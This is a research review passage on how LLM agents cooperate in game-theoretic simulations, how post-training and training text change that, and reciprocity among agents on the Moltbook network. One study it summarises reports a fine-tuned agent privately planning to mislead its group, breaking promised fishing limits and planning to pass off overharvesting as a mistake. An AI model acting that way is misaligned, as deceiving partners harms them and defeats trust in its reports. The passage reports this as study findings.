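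*Example: mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with 60% probability and otherwise defects.*
*Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. At 40% similarity, cooperating is worth only 0.8.*

On this reasoning, an agent should cooperate when similarity is above 50%. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash switched from defection to cooperation at almost exactly that point, whereas with low effort the change was gradual. More reasoning thus made the model follow the calculation more closely. The models' written reasoning mostly referred to their own payoff and rarely to the welfare of both players.

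A three-player public goods game was much harder for the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not contribute at all. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, there is only a 25% chance that both other players will follow an agent's lead, but the threshold should again be 50%. A player loses half a unit by contributing and gains half a unit for each other player who follows, so contributing raises its expected payoff if the expected number of followers is above one. With two other players, this requires each to follow more than half the time. The models seem to have had trouble extending the argument to a group.

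Gemini and Claude cooperated more at high similarity scores even when they were told the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which don't help predict another player's decision. Merely describing another agent as similar may encourage these two models to cooperate, so part of the effect may come from the wording rather than from reasoning about copies.

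## Imitation and selection in newer models and larger groups

Free riders earn more than contributors in the same public goods group, so cooperation may not last if agents copy whoever earns the most. Vallinder and Hughes's donor game used this kind of copying, but the models also rewrote each strategy as they passed it on, which made the effects of selection hard to separate from mutation bias. Other simulations avoid this problem by having the models write all the strategies in advance. A mathematical rule then determines which ones spread, and the program copies them exactly.

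### How written strategies compete

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, introduced this method with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model for strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and told it to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. For each attitude they collected 25 strategies in ordinary language, which ChatGPT-4o turned into short computer programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, in which each player scored 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

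The researchers then simulated populations of twelve agents. Each agent has an attitude, and for every match it draws one of the 25 strategies written with that attitude. After all the agents have played one another, the program clones one of them, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the clone replaces an agent picked at random. The cycle repeats until every agent has the same attitude. Unlike the donor game, this method has a neutral baseline, because if scores made no difference, an attitude that started with a third of the population would take over in a third of the runs.

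The outcome depends partly on how common each attitude is at the start. With the plainest prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points per round against one another, while its aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 against cooperative ones. Against aggressive strategies, the cooperative ones averaged 1.55 and the aggressive ones 1.81.

*Example: with 4 cooperative and 8 aggressive agents, a cooperative agent averages (3 × 3.00 + 8 × 1.55) / 11 = 1.95 and an aggressive one averages (4 × 2.09 + 7 × 1.81) / 11 = 1.91.*
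*With 2 cooperative and 10 aggressive agents, the averages are 1.68 and 1.86, so aggression pays better.*

When the models were told to be neutral, their strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Most roughly followed tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The neutral strategies cooperated with one another in nearly every round. This is the study's best evidence of inherited prosociality, because nobody had told the models to cooperate. Willis and colleagues suggest that the prosociality comes from the training that aligns models with human values. But tit-for-tat is the textbook answer to this game, so the models could equally well have learned it in pretraining.

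### Eight newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested models from four Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Both studies ran each simulation 500 times.

The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when actions were free of errors. The plain prompt describes the game directly, the scenario prompt disguises it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the self-critique prompt has the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. In the first three columns of figures, the attitudes are equally common at the start. In the last column, eight of the twelve agents start out aggressive, and the figure is an average over the three prompts.

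| Model | Plain prompt | Scenario | Self-critique | Aggressive majority at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If scores made no difference* | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 19% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 14% | 16% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% | 53% |
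| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% | 43% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% | 57% |

Aggression did worse than chance with every model, so the original result also holds for newer models and for models from developers in another country. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in the May study. With self-critique, its cooperative agents took over in 70% of runs, the highest rate for any of these models.

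Cooperation was sensitive to mistakes, however. When each action had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive takeovers became more common for all ten models and all three prompts. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-Max's rate rose from 1% to 44%. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make it harder to tell deliberate exploitation from an accident, so aggressive players can get away with more.

Zúñiga Bolívar also counted the combinations of model and prompt in which the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others. The count was 6 of 12 for the Chinese models, compared with the May study's corrected count of 10 of 12 for the Western models. This comparison is much less informative than it looks, because the cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically and often finished in a near-tie. When another model translated a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies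 into code, the count rose from 6 to 9, while aggressive takeovers with the plain prompt changed by at most 4 points.

### A harsh aggressor can make a model look kind

An aggressive attitude may fail to take over because the model writes good cooperative strategies or because it writes bad aggressive ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated under the plain prompt, even with cooperative opponents. Their opponents retaliated, and the aggressive agents averaged about 1.05 points per round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated 41% of the time with one another and 63% of the time with cooperative opponents. They earned 2.0 to 2.4 points, which helped them survive.

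A population taken over by Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive agents would therefore still cooperate fairly often, whereas one taken over by GPT-5.4 Mini's would hardly cooperate. When told to be neutral, GPT-5.4 Mini also wrote slightly less cooperative strategies than the other three models in the May study. Its neutral strategies cooperated with one another 88% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the others. GPT-5.4 Mini ranks first at least as much because its aggressive strategies fail as because of any inclination to cooperate.

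Self-critique usually made aggressive strategies more successful by making them less hostile. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones. After self-critique, the aggressive strategies earned 91% as much, and their takeover rate rose from 2% to 23%. A more capable model might therefore appear less cooperative in these simulations simply because it writes better strategies of every kind.

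### Groups of four and groups of sixty-four

Willis and three co-authors extended the method from pairs to larger groups in a study first released in February 2026. Its latest version uses strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The researchers used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" to ask for collective strategies, and words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested" to ask for selfish ones. Each model then translated its own strategies into code.

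The simulation has 512 users, each represented by an agent with a particular model and attitude. The agents play in random groups of 4 or 64, and the users then compare earnings and may switch to the model and attitude of someone else. The probability that a user copies another depends on the payoff gap Δ, the other's payoff minus its own. The usual formula for this kind of imitation is

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

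where β measures how strongly users respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they copy half the time whatever the gap, so no strategy has an advantage.

*Example: with β = 1, a user copies someone who earned 0.5 units more with a probability of 62%, and someone who earned 0.5 units less with a probability of 38%.*
*With β = 4, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.*

Agents play three games in which they can only cooperate or defect: a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which too few contributions lead to a disaster, and a common-pool resource game. The table gives results for β = 1 when each agent plays 16 games per generation. The researchers found little difference when agents played four games. Welfare is the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the population achieved, from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

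| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 63% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 19% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 54% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over most of the population in all three games. In groups of four, a substantial share of collective agents remained in the public goods and common-pool resource games, but not in the collective-risk game.

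An agent's attitude again predicted its behaviour only imperfectly. When the researchers raised β to 4, collective agents in the four-member resource game fell to 12% of the population, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies prevailed, and they conserved the resource well in small groups. As in GovSim, an agent that wants to keep harvesting has a selfish reason to hold back. That reason is much weaker in a group of 64, where each member bears only a small part of the damage it does.

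### Why size matters

With a multiplier of 2, a contributor to a public good gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 (2/64) in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss per unit therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.97, while the group's net gain stays at one unit.

*Example: suppose half of the population always contributes its 1 unit and the other half never does. In random groups of four, contributors average 1.25 units per round and free riders 1.75.*
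*In groups of 64, contributors average 1.02 and free riders 1.98.*

Free riders earn more at both group sizes, so the lower cost of contributing can slow their spread but not stop it. Cooperation in small groups also requires agents that respond to what others do. GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical collective strategy for the public goods game contributes if at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. When others play this strategy, an agent can recover the cost of contributing if its contribution brings the number of contributors up to half the group.

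One agent's choice is far more likely to determine whether the group reaches the halfway mark when the group is small. Suppose each of the other members contributes with a probability of 70%. In a group of four, the agent's choice is decisive 19% of the time. In a group of 64, it is decisive only if exactly 31 of the other 63 members contribute, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. A free rider in a large group can therefore expect the others to behave as before.

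Chance also helps cooperators in small groups. If half of the population is collective, an agent's three partners in a group of four will all be collective one time in eight. Such groups do very well, and other users copy their members. In a group of 64, an agent's 63 partners are practically never all collective.

A larger population can help cooperation by letting successful groups spread their strategies, while a larger group removes each member's influence over the others. In Huynh and colleagues' catastrophe game, groups always had six players. When the population was a single group, imitation favoured the lowest contributor, and the models it favoured met the target in 47% of games at a 90% risk of catastrophe, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. At moderate and high risk, imitation stopped favouring the lowest contributor once the population was larger than one group, even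 if it was only seven or eight.

Huynh and colleagues also cite a June 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and co-workers, including Vallinder and Hughes, that compared selection among individuals with selection among groups. The population collapsed into defection when agents' prompts evolved through individual success, but the prompts remained prosocial when whole groups competed.

### The maker, the generation or the game?

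In the 2024 donor game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o last. GPT-5.4 Mini's result in May 2026 appears to reverse OpenAI's position, and Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its maker. But much of the apparent reversal comes from changing the game, because GPT-4o was already fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Its cooperative or neutral agents took over in 81–87% of balanced runs without errors, close to the 84–96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

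Some evidence suggests that a model's maker affects how cooperative it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced nearly the same results with the plain prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, which used a different kind of evolutionary tournament and also found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative. But Google's two models differed by 12 points with the plain prompt, as much as any two models from different makers in the May study. The August study concludes that the laboratory determines how cooperative a model is, but it tested only one model from each laboratory, so it cannot separate the laboratory's influence from traits specific to that model.

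In the May study, each maker's own model translated its strategies into code, so a difference between makers could reflect coding skill. The August study ruled this out by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies. With the plain prompt, the average rate of aggressive takeover was 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models, and laboratories differed more within each group than the two groups did from each other. Four of the six pairwise differences among the Chinese models were statistically significant. But the 500 runs for each model and prompt all used the same 75 strategies. More runs would give a more precise estimate for those strategies, but would not show how much the outcome would change if the model wrote another 75.

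The study of larger groups is the clearest reason not to rank models, because its results changed between versions. The first version compared six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, and asked for "exploitative" rather than selfish strategies. It also used a different selection rule, which kept the highest earners and had everyone else copy in proportion to payoffs. In groups of 64, Claude's exploitative strategies won at least 98 of 100 runs in every game. In the latest version, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies make up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective-risk game, while Claude's make up only 6% in each. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both versions, so its fall must come from the new competitors, wording or rules. Cooperation in groups of four also changed. In the first version, it survived well only in the common-pool resource game, and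 exploitative strategies won every run of the public goods game.

GPT-5.4 Mini therefore ranks as the most cooperative model in one study and supplies the selfish strategies that spread furthest in another. Its readiness to defect may explain both results. A strategy that always defects earns little in a two-player game because opponents retaliate, but in a group of 64 they cannot single it out, and it earns more than everyone who contributes. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that outcomes are cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but selfish in large groups, and asks whether the selection rule or the number of agents explains the difference. The size of the group agents play in seems a likelier cause, since selfish strategies did much worse in groups of four under the same selection rule. How cooperative a model appears depends more on the game than on who made the model or when.

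### What the written strategies leave out

These simulations can show which strategies spread, but the experimenters decided in advance that some would be selfish and others cooperative. Real users might ask for something in between, or give no instruction about attitude at all. So although selfish strategies took over large groups when the two kinds competed, this does not show that the models would become selfish without such instructions.

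The strategies also never change once the model has written them. A program can respond to an opponent's moves as its text specifies, but the model cannot replace it with a better one if it fails. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) let models write a new program every ten rounds, after seeing how their opponents behaved. Only the models told to use deception where it helped used feints, which models have less chance to develop when their strategies are fixed.

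Reputation is almost entirely missing from these simulations. In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy responds only to its current opponent's moves in the same match, which is direct reciprocity. In the latest version of the group study, players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated, so agents cannot identify and reward reliable contributors. They also cannot talk, choose their partners or punish a particular free rider. The collapse of cooperation in groups of 64 was observed in populations without these tools, and no comparable simulation has yet tested whether a public record of who contributed would prevent it.

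## Comparing models before and after post-training

Researchers have tried to trace a model's cooperation to a particular part of its training by comparing one model at several stages and by training copies of one model on different texts. *Coopshift* makes the broadest comparison of stages and follows up an earlier finding about agents that can see a long record of their own games.

### More history, less cooperation

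Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had two or three copies of a model play a social dilemma for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told the agents that another round would follow with 99% probability and that they should aim for the highest long-run total. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game.

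In the trust game, agents that saw no past rounds cooperated less than 15% of the time, and all seven models cooperated more once they could see the last two rounds. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. The size of the drop varied widely. In the trust game, cooperation fell from 93% to 7% for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 38% to 35% for Mistral 7B. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or more.

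The theory of direct reciprocity gives no obvious reason for such a fall, since a longer record gives an agent more information about its partner and does not make future cooperation less valuable. However, a longer record also keeps a single defection visible for longer. An agent that sees the last 80 rounds may still be responding to a defection long after it would have disappeared from a two-round record.

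Results from mixed pairs fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues paired a Llama 4 Scout agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw only two, the first cooperated 28 percentage points less than the second. Both played the same game, so the difference must come from how many rounds each could see.

### Content, reasoning and further training

To check whether long prompts simply confuse a model, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the length of the record cannot be the main cause of the drop. But the test does not show that the models were judging their partners, because a model that merely continues the most common pattern in its prompt would also cooperate more after 78 cooperative rounds.

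Removing written reasoning often helped too. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7% of its trust game choices when it had to reason first and in 100% when it gave only its answer. For each model, the researchers highlighted the game in which reasoning did the most harm, so this is the most extreme case. Gemma 3 12B did better with reasoning in the public goods game, earning 1.29 points per round with it and 1.00 without. Players in that game earn 1 point per round if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. The direction of reasoning's effect also differed between models in the earlier public goods experiments.

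Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on passages of written reasoning from the public goods game that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its contributions in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in games outside this training, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

The researchers take this as evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation. However, 98% of the chosen passages ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the circumstances. The cooperative action had different labels in the other games, so the model was probably not just repeating a label, but it could still have learned a general habit of cooperating. Pairing the trained model with a partner that always defects could test this, since an agent that looks ahead has no reason to keep helping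 such a partner.

### The same models at three stages

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues asked which stage of training produces this response to history. They tested seven families of small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) at three stages: the base model, the model after training on demonstrations of good answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

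In the donation game, each of three players can give up some of its own payoff to benefit both of the others. The group stays the same throughout, so the game tests direct rather than indirect reciprocity. In the assurance game, each player chooses between a safe payoff and a joint project that yields more only if enough others join. The table shows averages over the seven families. The first row covers the six games with two possible actions, and the other rows give cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible.

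| Measure | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when visible rounds rise from 2 to 40 | −1 point | −8 points | −11 points |
| Donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Longer history reduced cooperation in every family at both later stages, and the fall was larger than for the base model in every family except InternLM2, whose base model lost 8 points and final version only 3. Most of the extra fall was already present after demonstration training, which suggests that models acquire this response early in post-training, before developers train them with rewards. With only seven families, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the extra fall after demonstration training runs from about 14 points to almost zero.

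Small differences in how agents respond to a defection can grow large over 200 rounds. If an agent gives less after a bad round, its partners see a worse record and may give less in turn. The agents learn how to respond during training, but the decline in giving results from their interaction.

### Are base models kinder?

In the donation game, base models gave about 54% of the time at every benefit the researchers tried, while the post-trained versions gave between 9% and 16% of the time. Pretraining may produce kind models that post-training makes selfish, but a giving rate near one half that hardly changes with the payoffs could also mean that the base models were indifferent or choosing at random.

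The results for individual families complicate both readings. The last column of the table below shows average claims in the traveller's dilemma, scaled from 0% for the lowest allowed claim to 100% for the highest. Higher claims are more cooperative. All columns except the second are for base models.

| Base model | Donation | Donation after all three stages | Public goods | Assurance | Traveller's claim |
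|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 5% | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96% | 4% | 99% | 99% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 6% | 98% | 99% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 15% | 48% | 73% | 32% |
| InternLM2 7B | 42% | 35% | 37% | 41% | 37% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2% | 1% | 10% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 3% | 16% | 100% | 58% |

Three of the seven base models nearly always gave, two gave about half the time, and two almost never gave. Their average giving rate of 54% therefore doesn't represent most of them.

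The three models that seemed most generous may have just preferred the first option. SmolLM2 cooperated almost every time in the games with two options, but made almost the lowest possible claims in the traveller's dilemma. A model that always picks the first option would do the same if that option was cooperation in the other games and the lowest claim in the traveller's dilemma. In *The Memory Curse*, contributing to the public good was labelled A0 and the highest claim was labelled A3, which is consistent with this order. If *Coopshift* kept the same order, a preference for the first label could explain SmolLM2's results. DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 show a weaker form of the same pattern.

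These three families account for about 39 of the 44 points by which donations fell after post-training. In the public goods game, the overall fall in contributions came entirely from these three. The other four families all contributed more after preference or reward training than their base models did, and their average rose from 28% to 47%. Their donations still fell, though, from 23% to 13%.

The effect of history is more robust. A model that always picks the same option cannot respond to history, so including the three families makes the base models look less sensitive to it than they otherwise might. With those families excluded, longer history led to a drop of about 3 points in the base models and about 9 in the final versions.

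InternLM2 comes closest to choosing at random. Its base model cooperated 36–44% of the time in the five games where all players face the same two options, although the games reward very different behaviour. The assurance game rules out random choice as an explanation for OLMo 3 and Qwen3. In that game, the safe option earns 3 points and joining a failed project earns none.

*Example: if a successful project pays 4.2 points, joining is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 3 / 4.2 = 71%.*
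*If it pays only 3.15, the chance has to be above 95%.*

Joining does not require generosity, because a player that expects the others to join earns more by joining too. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models joined at least 96% of the time but donated at most 2%, so they distinguished a game in which cooperating can benefit the player immediately from one in which it never does. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, OLMo 3 volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit and 30% when it cost seven eighths.

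The behaviour of these two models looks more like following the payoffs than like generosity or confusion. Pretraining alone can therefore produce selfish behaviour in a donation game, and the *Coopshift* averages are poor evidence that base models share an inherited tendency to be generous.

### One decision and two hundred rounds

Liu and colleagues also asked each model for a single decision, with no history or mention of later rounds. In the public goods game, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 9 points more than the versions trained only on demonstrations, but over 200 rounds they fell 1 point behind. In the common-pool resource game, they went from 3 points ahead to 7 points behind.

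The volunteer's dilemma gives the clearest result because the comparison shifted in the same direction in all seven families. There, the models trained on preferences or rewards went from 3 points ahead of the demonstration-trained versions to 7 points behind. In the donation game, they gave slightly less than the demonstration-trained versions in both settings. Single-decision tests can therefore miss how later training affects cooperation, even when the game and payoffs are the same.

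The researchers also gave the models invented histories and told them either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99% probability. A selfish player should donate less in the last round, but the prospect of another round raised donations by only 3 points on average. In the common-pool resource game, the same prospect raised restraint by 6 points for base models and by 25 points for models with preference or reward training. Post-training seems to have made the models more responsive to the prospect of future rounds in this game, though not in general.

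Even in a stated last round, the models donated 61% of the time on average, compared with an average of 26% across the three stages over 200 rounds. This test used different histories from the long games, and it omitted the written rationale that the models were asked to give before each choice in those games. Either difference could have raised donations, so the low rates in the long games are not a fixed property of the models.

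One model family, Nemotron-Cascade, allowed a comparison of seven training stages. With 40 rounds visible, its average cooperation in six games fell from 54% in the base model to 39% after training on human preferences. Training to follow instructions then raised it to 56%, and it stayed between 54% and 58% through further training on mathematics, programming and software repair. Tom Davidson worried that training on automatically scored tasks like these might make models less considerate. It had no such effect on this one small model, but developers now train much larger models on far more of these tasks.

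### Less human or less kind?

Two other studies compared base and post-trained models by how well they predict people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) gave 120 pairs of models the rules and history of a game that a person had played, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the person's possible choices. The games were bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion, and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, and they included 10,050 human decisions.

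The base model predicted people's behavior better than its post-trained counterpart in 213 of 235 comparisons. This included 32 of 36 in the persuasion game, in which a seller recommends products over 20 rounds and buyers can judge the seller's past honesty. The post-trained models were more often the better predictors in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, and in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards textbook answers, which describe people fairly well in a single decision but miss much of the reciprocity and retaliation in later rounds.

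This seems to conflict with *Coopshift*, where the base models' own choices responded least to history, but predicting a person and playing a game are different tasks. A base model may have learned from its training text how people react to a betrayal without acting that way when asked to choose for itself. Shapira and colleagues also left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the valid answers, or neither predicted people reasonably well, whereas *Coopshift* kept all seven of its base models, including one whose choices looked random. When Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with unstructured text, the base models assigned less than 10% of their probability to valid answers, so a base model's apparent behaviour can depend heavily on the prompt's format.

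In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Instruction training, reasoning training and training on images all made models worse at predicting individual responses. The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. The effect of instruction training has grown in Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The cause seems to be what developers train for rather than post-training itself. Centaur, which researchers trained further on human responses, predicted people better even in experiments that were new to it.

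The two studies suggest that researchers who use post-trained agents to stand in for people may see more textbook behaviour than real groups would show. Neither result means that post-training makes models less kind. People also free-ride and retaliate, so a model that predicts people well must also predict their selfishness. Binz and colleagues found the largest gaps in experiments on language and reasoning, which have little to do with cooperation.

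### Egoists and altruists

Differences between finished models can look like differences in character. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), Li, Jia and Zhao placed 225 agents in a simulated city of nine blocks that each hold 50. Residents are most satisfied when their block is half full. Their satisfaction falls faster as the block empties than as it fills, so residents of sparse blocks gain by moving to crowded ones, even when this makes the city as a whole worse off.

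*Example: a resident of a block with 20 people has a satisfaction of 0.80. Moving to a block with 30 people raises it to 0.88.*
*The 19 people left behind lose 0.04 each and the 30 in the new block lose 0.02 each, so total satisfaction falls by 1.28.*

The researchers describe two stable types among older models that have since been replaced. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and a small Qwen model mostly served their own interests, but acted more altruistically when agents could post and endorse messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models consistently put the city first, even when doing so left them worse off.

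The message board's effect suggests that interaction can increase altruism in models that start with little of it. But every agent was instructed to consider both its own satisfaction and the total, which already encourages some altruism, so the two types may differ in how they interpret that instruction. DeepSeek R1, one of the altruists here, never contributed in the single-round public goods game of Li and Shirado, so any stable altruistic character it has does not carry over from one game to the other. Li and colleagues also compared finished models from different developers, so they could not trace either type to a particular part of training.

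### Changing what a model reads about people

Changing the training text while holding everything else fixed tests more directly whether the text matters. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, did this with Qwen3-32B, which had already been post-trained. They generated news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about how people use AI chatbots. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. A third set described users pursuing legitimate goals of their own, and a fourth described users simply completing a task. The sets covered the same 1,625 situations and differed mainly in the users' motives. Each set contained about 12,000 documents, and the researchers trained three copies of the model on each.

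The copies then played a trust game in which a player can send up to $10 to someone else. The amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. When they knew nothing about the recipient, the models trained on documents about helpful users expected more money back than those trained on documents about exploitative users, and sent more to people. Both sent more than the original Qwen3. When the experiment was repeated with OLMo 3.1 32B, the documents about exploitative users made the model less generous than the original. It sent a stranger $2.30 originally, $3.40 after the documents about helpful users and $1.10 after those about exploitative users.

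Reputation affected these choices differently depending on the models' training. After reading that a person had exploited others in ten earlier exchanges, the Qwen3 models trained on helpful users still sent $4.30, while those trained on exploitative users sent $0.08. The models trained on exploitative users sent $7.19 when a random device with the same poor record decided the return. Their training had apparently reduced their trust in people rather than their willingness to risk money. OLMo also sent more to a device than to a person with the same record, although the difference was smaller.

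Kumar and colleagues then had the models play Piatti and colleagues' fishing game. The table shows how many groups still had fish after twelve months.

| Group | Groups that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Five trained on helpful users | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Five trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |
| Four original, one trained on helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
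| Four original, one trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |

In mixed groups, the agent trained on exploitative users took an average of 23 tons in the first month, while the others took the sustainable 10. In every run, it wrote private plans to mislead the others, and after promising a limit, it took more than that in 82% of the following months. In one run, it planned to take 12 tons instead of the agreed 10 because it could explain the excess as a mistake.

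Discussion did not help the original agents protect the lake. Four agents would have sustained cooperation on their own, but with a fifth in the group, cooperation depended on how that agent had been trained.

The groups trained on documents about helpful users also did worse than the original groups, which is harder to explain by motives. Training on the documents made models more likely to reply in the wrong format, and a further round of training reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Some of the drop in survival may come from damage to the models' general abilities. Comparing the models trained on helpful and exploitative documents with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original model, because both sets of models went through the same procedure.

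The researchers checked whether the models had merely picked up bad behaviour from descriptions of misbehaving chatbots. They wrote new documents about exploitative users that left out how the assistant behaved, and a single agent trained on them still caused every group to collapse. Training on texts about misaligned AI had a weaker effect, and 5 of 15 groups with one such agent lasted the full year. The researchers also tested documents about misfortunes that were nobody's fault. These did not make the models suspicious of users, but the researchers could not get meaningful results in the fishing game, so they cannot rule out that any kind of gloomy text would contribute to a collapse.

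When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the models agreed 64% of the time that users are mostly exploitative, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text. Their behaviour followed their beliefs less closely. They sent a stranger $4.38 when the documents made up 1% of the text and $3.51 when they trained only on those documents. This additional training came after the models' ordinary post-training, so the experiment does not show how much the same documents would matter if a developer mixed them into the pretraining text.

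## Observations of AI agents on a live social network

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the game, the partners and the payoffs. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, let people watch agents interact without an assigned game. The agents write posts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down, much as people do on Reddit. Each agent has a public score, called karma, meant to reflect others' votes on its contributions. The site therefore has the parts of a reputation system, but it does not give agents a payoff for using them.

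### How Moltbook directs its agents

The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and works through a checklist at regular intervals. To join Moltbook, an agent installs a file with instructions to add the site to this checklist. From then on, it downloads a second file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows the instructions in it to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. Until 5 February, the interval was about four hours.

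Moltbook's operators can change what thousands of agents do by editing one file. An agent that comments on a stranger's post may be doing so only because the file lists commenting as a step.

### How often agents reply to each other

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. In 91.4% of the threads that had comments, the original poster never joined in. In 85.6%, no comment received a reply. The researchers counted a link from one agent to another whenever the first had responded to the second, and only 3.3% of links ran in both directions.

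*Example: A comments on posts by B, C and D, and only B ever comments on a post by A.*
*There are four links, and two of them (A to B and B to A) are mutual, so reciprocity is 50%.*

Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 22% to 60% for human platforms. The 22% refers to Twitter users who follow each other, which is a different kind of link, so the 30–60% range for online communities such as Reddit is the better comparison.

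Three other studies measured reciprocity over shorter periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covered two weeks, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered about a month.

| Study | Period | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Replying to a post or comment | 19.7% |
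| Li | 14 days | Commenting on a post | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 month | Commenting between a pair of agents | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Interacting with another agent | 3.3% |

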